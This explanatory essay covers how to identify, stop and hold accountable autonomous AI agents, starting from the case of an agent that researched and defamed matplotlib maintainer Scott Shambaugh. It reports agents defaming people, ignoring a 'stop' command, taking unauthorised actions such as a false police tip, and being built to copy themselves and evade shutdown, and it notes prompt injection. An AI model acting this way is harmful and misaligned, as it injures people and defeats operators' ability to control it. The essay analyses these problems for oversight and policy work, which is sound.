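On 11 February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had no way of finding out whose agent it was. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used tool for drawing graphs in the programming language Python. He had closed the agent's proposed change because the project accepts new code only if a person who understands it is involved. His post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) describes how the agent looked up his past contributions and personal information, then wrote a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition and included some made-up details.

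The agent didn't hide that it was an AI, but Shambaugh didn't know who was running it. In a later post, available as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he called the agent "untraceable" and asked its operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To prove the agent was theirs, the operator would send him a unique key and post the same key from one of the agent's accounts.

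Someone came forward as the agent's operator within about a week. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that this person gave no name and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published their statement in the fourth part of his series, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator said they ran the agent with OpenClaw on a separate virtual machine, gave it very little guidance, and did not read the attack before it went out. The statement says they "did tell it what to say", but the surrounding sentences suggest they left out a "not". They didn't explain why they kept the agent running for six days after the attack.

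The operator could post to the agent's blog, which is good evidence that they controlled the agent but doesn't show who they are. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location and demographic group but kept them private because he didn't want a witch hunt. In June, the AI Incident Database still listed the deployer as unknown.

A lawsuit might have revealed more about the operator. In the United States, someone can sue an unnamed defendant and ask a judge to order companies to hand over account records. GitHub might have had an email address for the operator, and the model providers might have had payment details. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

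### What "I am an AI agent" leaves out

People who receive an agent's message may want to know whether a machine wrote it, which agent sent it, and who answers for that agent. If the agent truthfully says "I am an AI agent," they learn only that a machine wrote the message. Shambaugh had that information from the beginning, and Jay had it when he opened Razzlo's email.

Even that answer can be wrong, since a person can pretend to be a bot. Shambaugh put the chance that no agent was involved in the attack at 5%. He put the chance that an agent acted without instructions to attack him at 75%, and the chance that an operator ordered or approved the post at 20%. His main evidence for an agent was 59 hours of continuous activity, with the attack about eight hours in.

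It can also be hard to tell what counts as the same agent. Rathbun's operator switched the models it ran on, and Rathbun could edit the file that described its personality. Software can also copy an agent or split it into versions that then behave differently. An identification scheme needs a rule for when a changed agent keeps its name.

Most records of online activity are kept on the assumption that a person is behind each action, which makes it harder to find out who answers for an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* reports that participants at a workshop agreed that the ability to tell who is acting, and for whom, remains deeply limited.

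### Agent identifiers

Researchers had worked on this problem before agents began emailing strangers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) defined an agent identifier as something attached to an agent's output that indicates whether an agent was involved, and possibly which one. Chan, Kolt and colleagues developed this into a design in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Their ID consists of a unique string of characters that refers to one running copy of an AI system, and information linked to that string, such as past incidents or the name of the company running the system. They compare the ID to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up that plane's maintenance history.

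A string of characters proves nothing by itself, because anyone can copy it. Chan and colleagues describe three kinds of attack:

- Someone changes the ID on its way to the recipient. An encrypted connection prevents this.
- Someone invents an ID and claims that a trusted company issued it. The company can prevent this by signing its IDs, so that anyone can check the signature against the company's published key.
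- Someone takes a real ID from one agent and attaches it to another agent's message. To stop this, the issuer has to tie the ID cryptographically to the particular message.

The recipient must also trust whoever issued the ID. If iLands issued one for Razzlo, Jay would be relying on PawLogic's word.

Even a genuine agent ID may not lead to a person. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a separate step, called identity binding, in which somebody checks the legal identity of a person or company and then connects it to the agent. They compare this to number plates, which everyone on the road can see but only some people can trace to an owner.

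Identifiers work best when the company running the agent also issues the ID. The 2024 paper left open how people who run their own agents would get an ID. It also described a workaround that Rathbun's operator later used. A user can build an agent on models from two companies, and neither company can tell that the combined agent exists. Users can also lend their IDs to others, as people do with other identity documents.

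The authors expected only modest benefits from IDs. In their example of an agent that makes scam phone calls, they said IDs would mostly save investigators time, since the police could already trace the calls through internet providers. The authors recommended limited experiments, particularly for agents that move money or contact people. In August 2026, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) still considered ID systems to be at an early stage.

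### Signed delegation

An operator can also vouch for an agent directly. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes doing this by building on the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another.

Suppose Owen, the operator in the botched fact-check example, wants his agent to show that it works for him. He first proves who he is to an identity provider, such as a bank or a company that manages logins. He then issues the agent a signed statement that it may sell fact-checks for up to $50 until the end of the month. The agent shows Nora the statement, and her software checks the signatures, the limit and the date. If Owen withdraws the permission, later checks should fail.

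Nora then knows that somebody authorised the sale, which would help her if Owen later claimed that his agent had exceeded its instructions. How much she knows about him depends on the identity provider. A bank will have checked his passport, but a free email service may have confirmed only that he has the password to the account.

Names can also be ambiguous. "Razzlo" may refer to one agent on iLands, but another platform could have its own Razzlo. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* therefore distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet.

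Large companies already use much of this technology for software inside their own networks. Ordinary users often just give the agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the American standards agency, warns that this makes the agent hard to tell apart from its user. The website's records will show that the user logged in, even if it was the agent. FIDO, an industry group, is working on separate credentials for agents, but the post describes that work as early.

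A valid delegation also can't prevent every unwanted action. An attacker could use prompt injection to make Owen's agent sell Nora something absurd for $49, and her checks would still pass. Requiring Owen to approve each sale would help only if he read each request carefully. NIST points out that people who get too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them.

### Signed web requests

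When a program visits a website, it normally sends a name identifying itself, but nothing prevents that name from being false. Web Bot Auth, a standard still in development, adds a signature that works much like DKIM's in email. The company running the agent signs each request, and the website checks the signature against the company's published key. Tech Policy Press compares this to the difference between a person in a costume shouting that they are a police officer and one with a badge that others can check.

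OpenAI has signed the requests of its ChatGPT agent since 2025. Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attacks and unwanted traffic, checks such signatures for its customers.

The signature identifies the company running the agent but not the user who gave it a task. It is therefore most useful when the company is willing to investigate complaints. A hobbyist can also sign requests with a key published on their own website, but this proves only that the requests came from whoever controls that website. A thief who steals a company's secret key can sign requests in its name until the company replaces the key.

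Web Bot Auth wouldn't have told Jay anything new about Razzlo, because the email already named iLands and DKIM can confirm a message's domain.

### Payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with the backing of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard and PayPal. It is a way to prove that a person approved an agent's purchase. The person signs a "mandate", a digital record of what the agent may buy and on what conditions. If the person is present, they can sign for the exact contents of the basket. Otherwise they sign a more general instruction in advance, for example to buy market data for no more than $5. The seller and the payment firm can keep the mandate as evidence for disputes.

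Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol a month later. It uses signatures like those in Web Bot Auth to show a shop that Visa has approved an agent and that the agent is there to buy something for a customer. The customer's bank has already checked the customer's identity.

These schemes probably come closest to linking an agent with a verified person, because banks already have to verify their customers' identities. Their main weakness is that mandates can be vague. An agent told to buy "useful data" for $5 can waste the money without breaking its instructions. Sixty companies support the system, but few customers may be using it.

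However, the mandates identify agents that buy things, so they are little help to people who get cold emails from agents trying to sell, as Razzlo was. A mandate could help a data shop check Razzlo's purchases, but Jay couldn't use it to find out who would receive his $20. He would learn more by insisting on paying by card, although on iLands the verified account might belong to PawLogic rather than to Razzlo's user.

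### A register on a blockchain

ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on Ethereum, a public blockchain, where it went live in early 2026. The operator creates a numbered entry that links to a file describing the agent's services and how to contact it. Clients can leave feedback, and independent checkers can record whether they verified a piece of work. No company can quietly delete this history or refuse to list an agent.

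An entry in the register proves that the same cryptographic key controls the agent today as last month. That could be useful to a client, since an agent with two years of good feedback has a reputation to lose. But nobody checks who owns the key. An operator with a bad record can create a new entry, and an operator with many agents can have them give one another good feedback. The register is much better at showing which agent a client is dealing with than who answers for it.

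### Checking Razzlo's email

Hadfield and colleagues propose a way to combine several of these ideas. Their design came out of an August 2026 workshop with 25 participants from universities, AI companies, regulators and industry. An independent registry would record the name of the person or company behind each agent and give the agent a pseudonym. Other people would see the pseudonym instead of the name. Each agent would also have a profile with details such as the model it runs on and what its operator has authorised it to do.

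Nobody has built this for cold email. If somebody did, and Razzlo were registered, Jay's check might go like this:

1. Jay's mail server uses DKIM to confirm that the message came from iLands.app.
2. His mail program finds Razzlo's pseudonym and a signature covering the text of the offer. It checks the signature with a key from the registry, which rules out the possibility that another agent copied Razzlo's pseudonym.
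3. The program asks the registry whether the pseudonym is valid. The registry confirms that a responsible person or company is on file, but doesn't name them. If Jay isn't interested in the offer, he can stop here.
4. Jay likes the offer, so he asks to see parts of the profile. He learns which model Razzlo uses and that its operator has authorised it to sell research for up to $50.
5. The brief turns out to be worthless and nobody answers his complaint. Jay goes to court, and the court orders the registry to release the operator's name and address.

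Most people would never reach the last step in a dispute over $20. The check would still be useful, because the operator would know that a customer could. The registry could also forward complaints without revealing a name, which would help in small disputes.

The operator might have registered with a stolen passport, or the registry might be in a country that ignores the court's order. The registry can confirm who registered Razzlo, but not that the brief will be any good. An operator could also skip registration. Jay's mail program would then have to deliver the message, flag it or throw it away. The scheme depends heavily on which it does, because operators have little reason to register if unregistered agents reach the inbox just as easily.

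Hadfield and colleagues call for "pairwise" pseudonyms, which in identity systems usually means that an agent has a different pseudonym for each person it deals with. This stops companies from tracking an agent across the internet, but it would also stop Sebo and Smith from comparing their emails to see whether one operator was behind several of them. The registry would have to check that for them.

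### What regulators are working on

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), held a call for evidence on AI agents from 8 October to 20 November 2026. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, Rijo (2026) counted 30 requests for evidence under six themes, from data security to the legal grounds for using personal data. Some concern six-part agent IDs and logs that record an agent's identity next to each of its actions.

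The ICO also wants to know how companies make these logs tamper-evident. A common method is to give each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone alters an entry, its fingerprint changes, and so do all those that follow. A person who controls the whole log can still alter an entry and recalculate the fingerprints, so someone else needs to keep a copy of a recent one.

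Such a log could help resolve a dispute over who told an agent to do something. Rathbun's operator published no full activity log, so Shambaugh had to infer what happened from the times of the agent's posts on GitHub and the shape of the apostrophes in the operator's statement.

According to Rijo, the answers will inform the ICO's guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. In an earlier report, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for how they use personal information, even if they try to blame the agent. It also admitted that policy alone can't solve many of the problems that agents create.

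In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose standards companies often follow voluntarily, is doing most of the official work. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity should contain, whether that identity should last for one task or longer, and how to link an agent's actions to a human's approval. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. By November, NIST had published a summary of the comments and was taking feedback on a rolling basis. The project's web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses the term "SI agents", for super intelligence.

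The project starts with agents that companies use internally, for tasks such as managing calendars or writing software. Booth and colleagues say it won't initially cover external agents from untrusted sources, although later stages might. Starting there makes sense because a company can control its own agents and the systems they use. But the initial scope excludes both Razzlo and Rathbun, so NIST's first results are unlikely to help anyone who gets an email from a stranger's agent.

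The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require NIST to find or develop open standards for checking an agent's identity, registration and actions (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Certified agents would be presumed to comply with the law, though opponents could try to rebut that presumption.

### Privacy and anonymity

An agent's ID can reveal a lot about its user. If a personal assistant shows the same ID to a pharmacy, a political group and a divorce lawyer, anyone who collects the records could work out who the user is and what is going on in their life. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies tracking people across websites. They also warn that thieves could steal a database linking IDs to users, and that governments could force companies to identify the users of particular agents.

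People sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous. An employee might use an agent to report a crime at work, and a registry that holds the employee's name is a risk even if it promises secrecy. Naming someone can also cause harm. Shambaugh thought that publishing his clues would do more harm than good, even though he had been the victim.

Keeping names in a registry and releasing them only through a legal process seems a reasonable compromise for agents that sell things. Businesses already have to give up some anonymity. American law, for example, requires a postal address in commercial email. The case for requiring an ID is much weaker when an agent only reads public web pages or asks a question. Hadfield and colleagues also favour stricter requirements for riskier activities. They point out that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash.

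### Who decides which agents count?

Someone has to decide whose signatures to accept, and that gives them power over everyone else. If most websites trusted only agents approved by Visa, Cloudflare or a few large AI companies, a small developer's well-behaved agent might be unable to use much of the internet. A platform could also favour its own agents over its competitors'.

Goodman (2026), a law professor, argues that independent agents could instead weaken the big platforms' hold over their users, for example by comparing prices or steering people past manipulative website designs. Senator Mark Warner's draft of the AI AGENT Act, published in June, was meant to encourage such agents. These agents would need a way to identify themselves that doesn't depend on a rival's permission.

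Websites once had to buy the certificates that browsers use to confirm they have reached the right site. Then Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing them automatically for free. Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for people who run their own agents. But a free certificate proves only that its holder controls a web address, and a free agent ID wouldn't establish who the operator is either, unless somebody paid to check.

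### Why hide?

An operator looking for customers may do better by hiding that the sender is an agent. Tenner complained that websites treat a bot that declares itself the same as one that hides, and many of them do. Rathbun's openness about being an AI made it easy to apply matplotlib's policy, and the same code submitted under an invented human name might have got a proper review.

Suppose a forum refuses every agent that declares itself and catches 70% of those that don't. An operator who signs up ten declared agents gets none in, while one who signs up ten undeclared agents gets about three in. If there is no penalty for getting caught, operators do better by not declaring their agents. IDs wouldn't change this, because dishonest operators wouldn't use them.

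W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026) records a meeting of a group that works on digital credentials. The group banned bots from its mailing list after recent problems with them. At the same meeting, it watched a demonstration of a proposed identity standard for agents. Members can want a better way to identify agents without wanting their messages, but a ban gives the agents' operators no reason to identify them.

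The forum could give the operator a reason to be honest. For example, it could let a registered agent post once a day and ban the operator's other agents if one is caught hiding. Chan and colleagues suggest that a website could let agents with IDs skip a captcha and limit how quickly agents without IDs can make requests. They also propose separate channels to keep agents' traffic away from everyone else's. An email provider could similarly deliver registered agents' offers to a folder that people open when they want to buy something.

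These rewards are worth trying, but they put a burden on the people who receive the agents' work. Matplotlib's maintainers were already struggling with a flood of poor machine-written code, and knowing who had sent each piece wouldn't have given them more time to review it. Some websites will reasonably decide that they don't want agents at all, and operators who want access to those sites will keep hiding their agents.

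## Who can stop an agent, and how?

Jay can block Razzlo's address in a few seconds without knowing who runs it, but Razzlo would carry on writing to other people. To stop that, somebody has to take away something the agent needs.

An agent needs a machine to run the loop, a model, a way to send messages, and money to pay for the rest. Different companies often supply these, and each can withdraw what it supplies. The table starts with the recipient and works inward. The speeds are rough estimates, especially for complaints and court cases.

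| Who | What they can see | What they can do | How fast | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Messages in their own inbox | Block, opt out, report | Seconds | Mail to other people |
| Mail provider | Mail from one sender to many customers, and spam reports | Filter or refuse a message, a server or a whole domain | Seconds, once it recognises the sender | Anything the agent does outside email |
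| Platform | Its agents' messages, memories, balances and users | Limit mail, or pause one agent or all of them | Minutes, once it decides to act | Agents hosted elsewhere |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, and its logs if they keep any | Change the goal, remove tools, switch the agent off | Minutes, if they are watching | Messages already sent |
| Hosting company | Who pays for the server, how much traffic it sends, complaints | Disconnect the server | Minutes to do, often days to decide | Accounts and copies elsewhere |
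| Payment firm | The account holder and the payments | Hold money or close the account | Immediately for new payments | Agents that take no money or use another firm |
| Model provider | Text that passes through its model, and the customer's account | Refuse a request, slow or close the account | Seconds for an automatic refusal, longer for an investigation | Agents on other models |
| Regulator or court | Complaints, and records it can demand | Fine people or order them to act | Days in an emergency, otherwise months or years | People it can't identify, or countries that ignore its orders |

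### One message, or every agent

Jay's mail program can stop one message by filing Razzlo's offer as spam, and PawLogic can stop one agent by pausing Razzlo. PawLogic could also turn off outgoing email for all iLands agents, which would end their cold emails but still let them trade with one another. But people could keep building agents elsewhere that email strangers to make money. Reducing this behaviour more widely would take rules that cover many platforms, such as those set by large mail providers, model providers and lawmakers.

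Telling even one agent to stop may not be enough. When an operator types "stop" in a chat, the software adds the word to the text the model reads, and the model may not respond by stopping. This happened to Summer Yue with the agent that was deleting her emails. Ending the program stops the agent whatever the model generates.

Shutting down an agent's machine may not be enough if the agent has used other services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* covers a May 2026 workshop where participants discussed why isolating one machine may not contain an agent. For example, an operator could shut down a laptop and forget that the agent had queued a week of emails with an outside mail service. The operator would also need to cancel the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses to get into other systems. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response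 Road Map*, participants warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Automatic limits are therefore safer than an off switch that someone has to remember to use.

### Why opting out of one agent does so little

Suppose 10,000 agents on a platform are looking for customers, and each has a 1 in 250 chance of emailing a philosopher in any week. She gets about 40 emails a week, roughly what Sebo reported. Every email has an opt-out link that blocks only the agent that sent it, and she uses it every time.

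After the first week, 40 agents can't write to her again, but 9,960 still can. After a year, about 10,000 × (1 − 1/250)^52, or 8,120, still can. She has opted out almost 1,900 times and still gets about 32 emails a week. If 40 new agents join the platform every week, she keeps getting about 40 emails a week.

Limiting how many emails each agent can send doesn't help her either. At one email a day each, the 10,000 agents could send 10,000 emails a day. Her 40 emails would all be within the limit, because each comes from a different agent.

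A do-not-contact list that covers every agent on the platform solves her problem with one entry. iLands' option to unsubscribe from all its mail should have this effect. The platform's mail software should check the list immediately before sending each message, because a model could overlook a list that was only part of its instructions.

The platform could also limit how often its agents, taken together, write to the same stranger. This would help people who haven't opted out. If she did nothing, the philosopher would get 12 emails a year under a limit of one a month, compared with about 2,080 without a limit. The platform would have to choose which agent gets to write. It could pick the most relevant offer, which would reward agents for researching their recipients properly. Tang has said only that iLands is reviewing such controls.

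If there were 20 such platforms, the philosopher would have to opt out 20 times or accept up to 240 emails a year. A shared opt-out list would fix this, but it would also be a list of working email addresses, which was one of the FTC's objections to a national registry. The operator could keep the list private and tell platforms only whether a given address is on it. They would also have to limit the number of queries, or a spammer could test millions of guessed addresses.

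An operator with a home-made agent might never consult the list, so mail providers would probably have to enforce it, for example by sending offers to spam if the sender's domain doesn't take part. The list would also need exceptions for replies to the philosopher's own messages and for messages such as a warning about a security flaw on her website.

Mail providers already put some pressure on platforms. According to Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, senders can check how Gmail users respond to their mail and get a warning if they exceed the recommended spam threshold. PawLogic could use this feedback as an early sign that its agents were annoying people.

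### What the model providers forbid

OpenAI doesn't allow customers to use its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Its rules for ChatGPT agent also prohibit spam and concealing the role of AI. Whether Razzlo's offer would break these rules depends on what counts as spam. Thousands of polite, well-researched emails from the same platform look like spam, even though a single one may not.

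OpenAI's rules on political campaigns are much more specific. They ban the automated distribution of campaign emails, even if a person reviews each one first. An agent that writes to voters for a candidate clearly breaks them. OpenAI could write an equally clear rule for commercial offers, though it would also apply to businesses that use AI to write ordinary sales mail.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has additional guidelines for agents, which list examples of "scaled abuse" such as spamming government services, emergency systems or crisis helplines, and running multiple accounts to avoid detection. A $20 offer to a software developer is very different from those examples. Anthropic's changes on agentic use took effect in September 2025, almost a year before iLands opened.

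Both companies close accounts. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned accounts linked to romance scammers, influence operations and Chinese law enforcement. There seems to be no public record of a provider suspending anyone over an agent's cold emails, but it may have happened, since providers don't announce every suspension.

A provider can also act against a whole class of agents at once. Anthropic cut off third-party agents in April 2026, and PYMNTS's *Third-Party Agents Lose Access as Anthropic Tightens Claude Usage Rules* points to cost as the reason. An agent working through the night could use more computing than most users need in a month, which a flat $20 subscription didn't cover. Anthropic acted quickly when agents were costing it money, but we can't infer much from that about how it would respond to agents that bother strangers.

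Model providers are also badly placed to deal with one bad agent on a platform. If Anthropic closed PawLogic's account, every iLands agent that runs on Claude would stop, including the well-behaved ones, while the agents on DeepSeek or GPT would continue. A provider would do better to send PawLogic the offending text and ask it to deal with the agent.

### Complaining to somebody who can act

Most mail programs have a spam button, and some websites now have a similar one for AI-generated content. The Indian Express' *Sick of AI slop?* reports that LinkedIn has developed a button for flagging "AI slop". Anthropic accepts reports of harmful output by email or through a thumbs-down button in its products, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*.

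These channels don't help Jay much. Razzlo's text arrived in his own inbox, where Anthropic has no report button, and he couldn't tell which company's model had written it. A patient recipient can often work out from an email's headers which server sent it, then complain to the hosting company. But a complaint about one polite offer looks trivial. The hosting company would take it more seriously if it knew that 500 other people had received similar offers, and usually only the platform or a large mail provider can count them.

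A better system would let Jay forward the whole message to one place, which would identify the platform, combine his complaint with others and tell him what happened. Agent identifiers would make this easier, because the complaint would reach the right operator even if Razzlo had changed its name.

### The October 2026 practices

In the US, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for handling incidents in which an AI agent exceeds its instructions. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the practices are for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents, particularly before release. They can also apply to organisations that deploy them, but the agencies didn't design them for small jobs such as a $20 research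 brief.

National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* overstates the case by calling this the first government effort to advise designers and deployers of agents on such risks. Edwards (2026) reported in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* that the American, Australian, British, Canadian and New Zealand security agencies had already released guidance on deploying agents in critical infrastructure and defence by the start of May.

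The October document defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders and unauthorised payments. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so the result of tricking an agent with a prompt injection isn't a control incident.

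Razzlo's email to Jay probably wouldn't be a control incident either. PawLogic gave its agents email and a reason to earn, and no one seems to have told Razzlo not to write to strangers. The false fact-check that Nora bought wouldn't count, because the agent was doing the job Owen gave it, though badly. If Owen had blocked his agent from emailing anyone without his approval and it had found a way around the block, that would be a control incident.

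Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that the existing federal definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm, according to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a new part of its main incident guidance for misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. The new part would fit commercial agents much better than the existing definitions do.

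Many of the October practices would still be useful to a platform. The agencies recommend that operators restrict an agent to approved network destinations, route its traffic through a gateway they monitor, and keep the logs where it can't change them. If something goes wrong, operators should shut down the affected run automatically, pause similar agents, and cancel any credentials the agent obtained. Operators should restart only after checking that the new controls would have caught the problem, for example by replaying what the agent did.

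If an iLands agent started emailing people about made-up errors on their websites to get their attention, PawLogic would pause it and any other agents that had picked up the same method. It would run the old emails through its new filter, and let the agents send mail again only if the filter caught those emails. It would also tell the recipients that the reports were false. An operator with one agent on a laptop couldn't do all this, but could at least keep a log and require approval for messages to strangers.

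A law firm's article in National Law Review predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, even though they are voluntary. This seems likely for companies that train advanced models. A court would hardly expect Owen to hire an outside auditor for his fact-checking agent, but it might ask why he had no reliable way to stop it.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga criticises the agencies for concentrating on the labs. By his account, four labs disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. One Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a made-up tip that went undetected for 72 days. OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. He sells security services, so he has an interest in the problem,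 but his complaint is fair. The practices recommend notifying those affected, but nobody can do that until someone notices the incident. On 9 October the White House's Super Intelligence Force called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

### If the operator downloads the model

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. If an operator runs such an open-weight model on a rented server, the company that made it never sees the agent's text and has no account to close. It can change its usage policy, but it can't switch off a copy already downloaded. There may also be no platform that could stop the agent.

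The hosting company can still disconnect the server, even if the agent is ownerless, meaning that no identifiable person controls it. The company usually doesn't look at what its customers run, so it depends on complaints, but it has payment details that might help a court find the operator. Renting a machine that can run a capable model also tends to cost far more than the 23 cents a day an average iLands agent spends, and somebody has to keep paying for it.

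Some operators pay a company by the token to run an open-weight model for them. That company can see the text and close the account, much as Anthropic or OpenAI could, although its rules may be looser.

Mail providers and payment firms can refuse to serve an agent whatever model it uses. An agent that sells research briefs has to email its offers, receive replies and collect money, and someone can refuse it at each step. Cryptocurrency weakens the payment firms' control but doesn't remove it, since some stablecoin issuers can freeze coins and most exchanges check identities before paying out dollars. An agent that needs nothing from its recipients is harder to stop. MJ Rathbun, for example, needed only a place to publish its attack on Shambaugh.

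### Blocking the wrong agent

Suppose a platform has 10,000 agents, of which 100 are abusive. Its detection software catches 90% of the abusive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. If the platform suspends every agent the software flags, it suspends 90 abusive agents and 198 innocent ones. More than two-thirds of the suspensions are mistakes, even though the software classifies about 98% of agents correctly.

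Email senders already have this problem. According to IBM's *The hidden email crisis that costs companies billions*, one in six legitimate marketing emails never reaches the inbox. Study Hall, a newsletter about journalism jobs, has about 50,000 subscribers. The share of readers who opened it fell from around 80% to 10% after mail providers began treating it as spam. The only remedy its owner knew of was a Google form, which he compared to screaming into the void.

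Google's *Email sender guidelines* warns that a sender can also suffer for spam that somebody else sent from a shared IP address. In March 2026, Peep K reported in *gmail.com suspects your message is spam and rejected it* that Gmail had rejected all mail from a company's domain for 28 days, although the company's sender authentication was in order. One of the company's internet provider's addresses had been on a blocklist.

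Model providers make disputed decisions too. Anthropic closed many accounts from 1 October 2026, and Inc. Russia reports that the notices cited suspicious signals and offered an appeal. Many of those affected were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude, so it may simply have been enforcing its rules. But in AppleInsider.ru's *Меня заблокировали в Claude* ("I was blocked on Claude"), a user says he connected from Finland and paid with his own Uzbek card, both of which Anthropic accepts. He says Anthropic rejected his appeal in less than three days and never told him what he had done. Nobody has confirmed his story. A company fighting fraud has some reason to keep its methods secret, but a user who isn't told what he did wrong can't correct it.

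Websites are also blocking agents that people send on errands. Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026) reports that Delta stops agents from booking flights and that JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab keep them out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Meta argues that a shop that blocks a personal agent turns away the customer behind it. That argument is good when an agent is buying shoes its user asked for, but not when it is offering Jay a brief he never requested. Courts haven't settled how far websites can restrict agents. A judge ordered the AI company Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon, an appeals court reversed the order in August, and Amazon has filed an amended complaint.

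Companies can reduce the harm from mistakes by blocking as little as they need to. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that organisations may suspend a whole system unnecessarily if they can't see how far an incident has spread. If PawLogic suspects Razzlo of spamming, it can block Razzlo's emails to strangers and let Razzlo finish the briefs that customers have paid for. If it has to stop Razzlo completely, it should refund those customers.

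A permanent suspension should come with a reason and a review by somebody who didn't make the original decision. The platform can allow one appeal per operator, so that a spammer with 1,000 agents can't file 1,000 appeals. It can also keep the agents' outgoing mail off during the review, so that strangers don't get unwanted mail in the meantime.

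## What if no one who can pay stands behind the agent?

Blocking an agent prevents further harm but doesn't compensate the people it has already harmed. When Owen's agent wrongly reported that the builder Paul Reeve had a fraud conviction, Reeve could sue Nora, who had published the accusation. Now suppose Owen's agent publishes its background checks on builders itself, on a website that earns money from advertising, so there is no Nora to sue. It lists the supposed conviction under Reeve's name, and Reeve loses $10,000. Owen used a false name, and the only money Reeve can find is $50 in the agent's wallet.

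Owen may be hiding or broke, or he may have lost interest months ago and left the agent running. Walking away doesn't end his liability for what he set up, but it makes him harder to find. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, point out that legal scholars have often treated defendants who disappear and defendants who can't pay as the same problem. They propose separating the two, which helps here because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

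### How close are ownerless agents?

Some agents are already ownerless, meaning that no identifiable person answers for them. For example, nobody has publicly named the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. Rathbun's operator could still switch it off, but a more extreme kind of agent would pay its own bills and keep running after its operator had gone.

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels on the way there:

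1. A person supplies the agent's money and accounts, and can end it by withdrawing them.
2. The agent earns enough to cover its costs, but the company hosting it can still shut it down.
3. The agent copies itself to new servers faster than anyone removes the copies.
4. It also changes its own code and methods when platforms change their rules.

Razzlo and Tenner are both at the first level. To reach the second, an agent must expect to earn enough to cover the costs of its model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Most agents with published accounts haven't managed this. Qu and colleagues cite a more promising case, based on a LinkedIn post, in which an agent reportedly made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, or about ten cents each. They also cite low early scores on the Remote Labor Index. Those scores have since risen sharply, but agents still have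 trouble finding customers.

At the third level, an agent spreads only if it starts copies faster than it loses them. One that starts two copies a week and loses three will die out. Qu and colleagues argue that cloud companies and governments can make such agents rare but can't rule them out.

Some developers try to make their agents hard to stop from the beginning. They run the agent and store its wallet key in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read or change. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong (2026) give the example of Spore.fun, where agents issue their own cryptocurrency tokens and create new agents. They write that even the person who deploys one of these agents can't terminate it alone.

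People who build such agents say that some of them can be stopped. For *Trustless Autonomy*, Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) interviewed 13 people with experience of deploying them. They concluded that these agents have no kill switch by default, but one developer said that Spore.fun had added one, so the server stops running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. Another interviewee said that most agents would collapse if they lost their data feeds or access to outside services. A third said that their team could keep an agent running or stop it, and so remained legally responsible for whatever it did.

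Giving an agent a wallet doesn't remove this control. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out, operators can still shut down the model or the servers it relies on.

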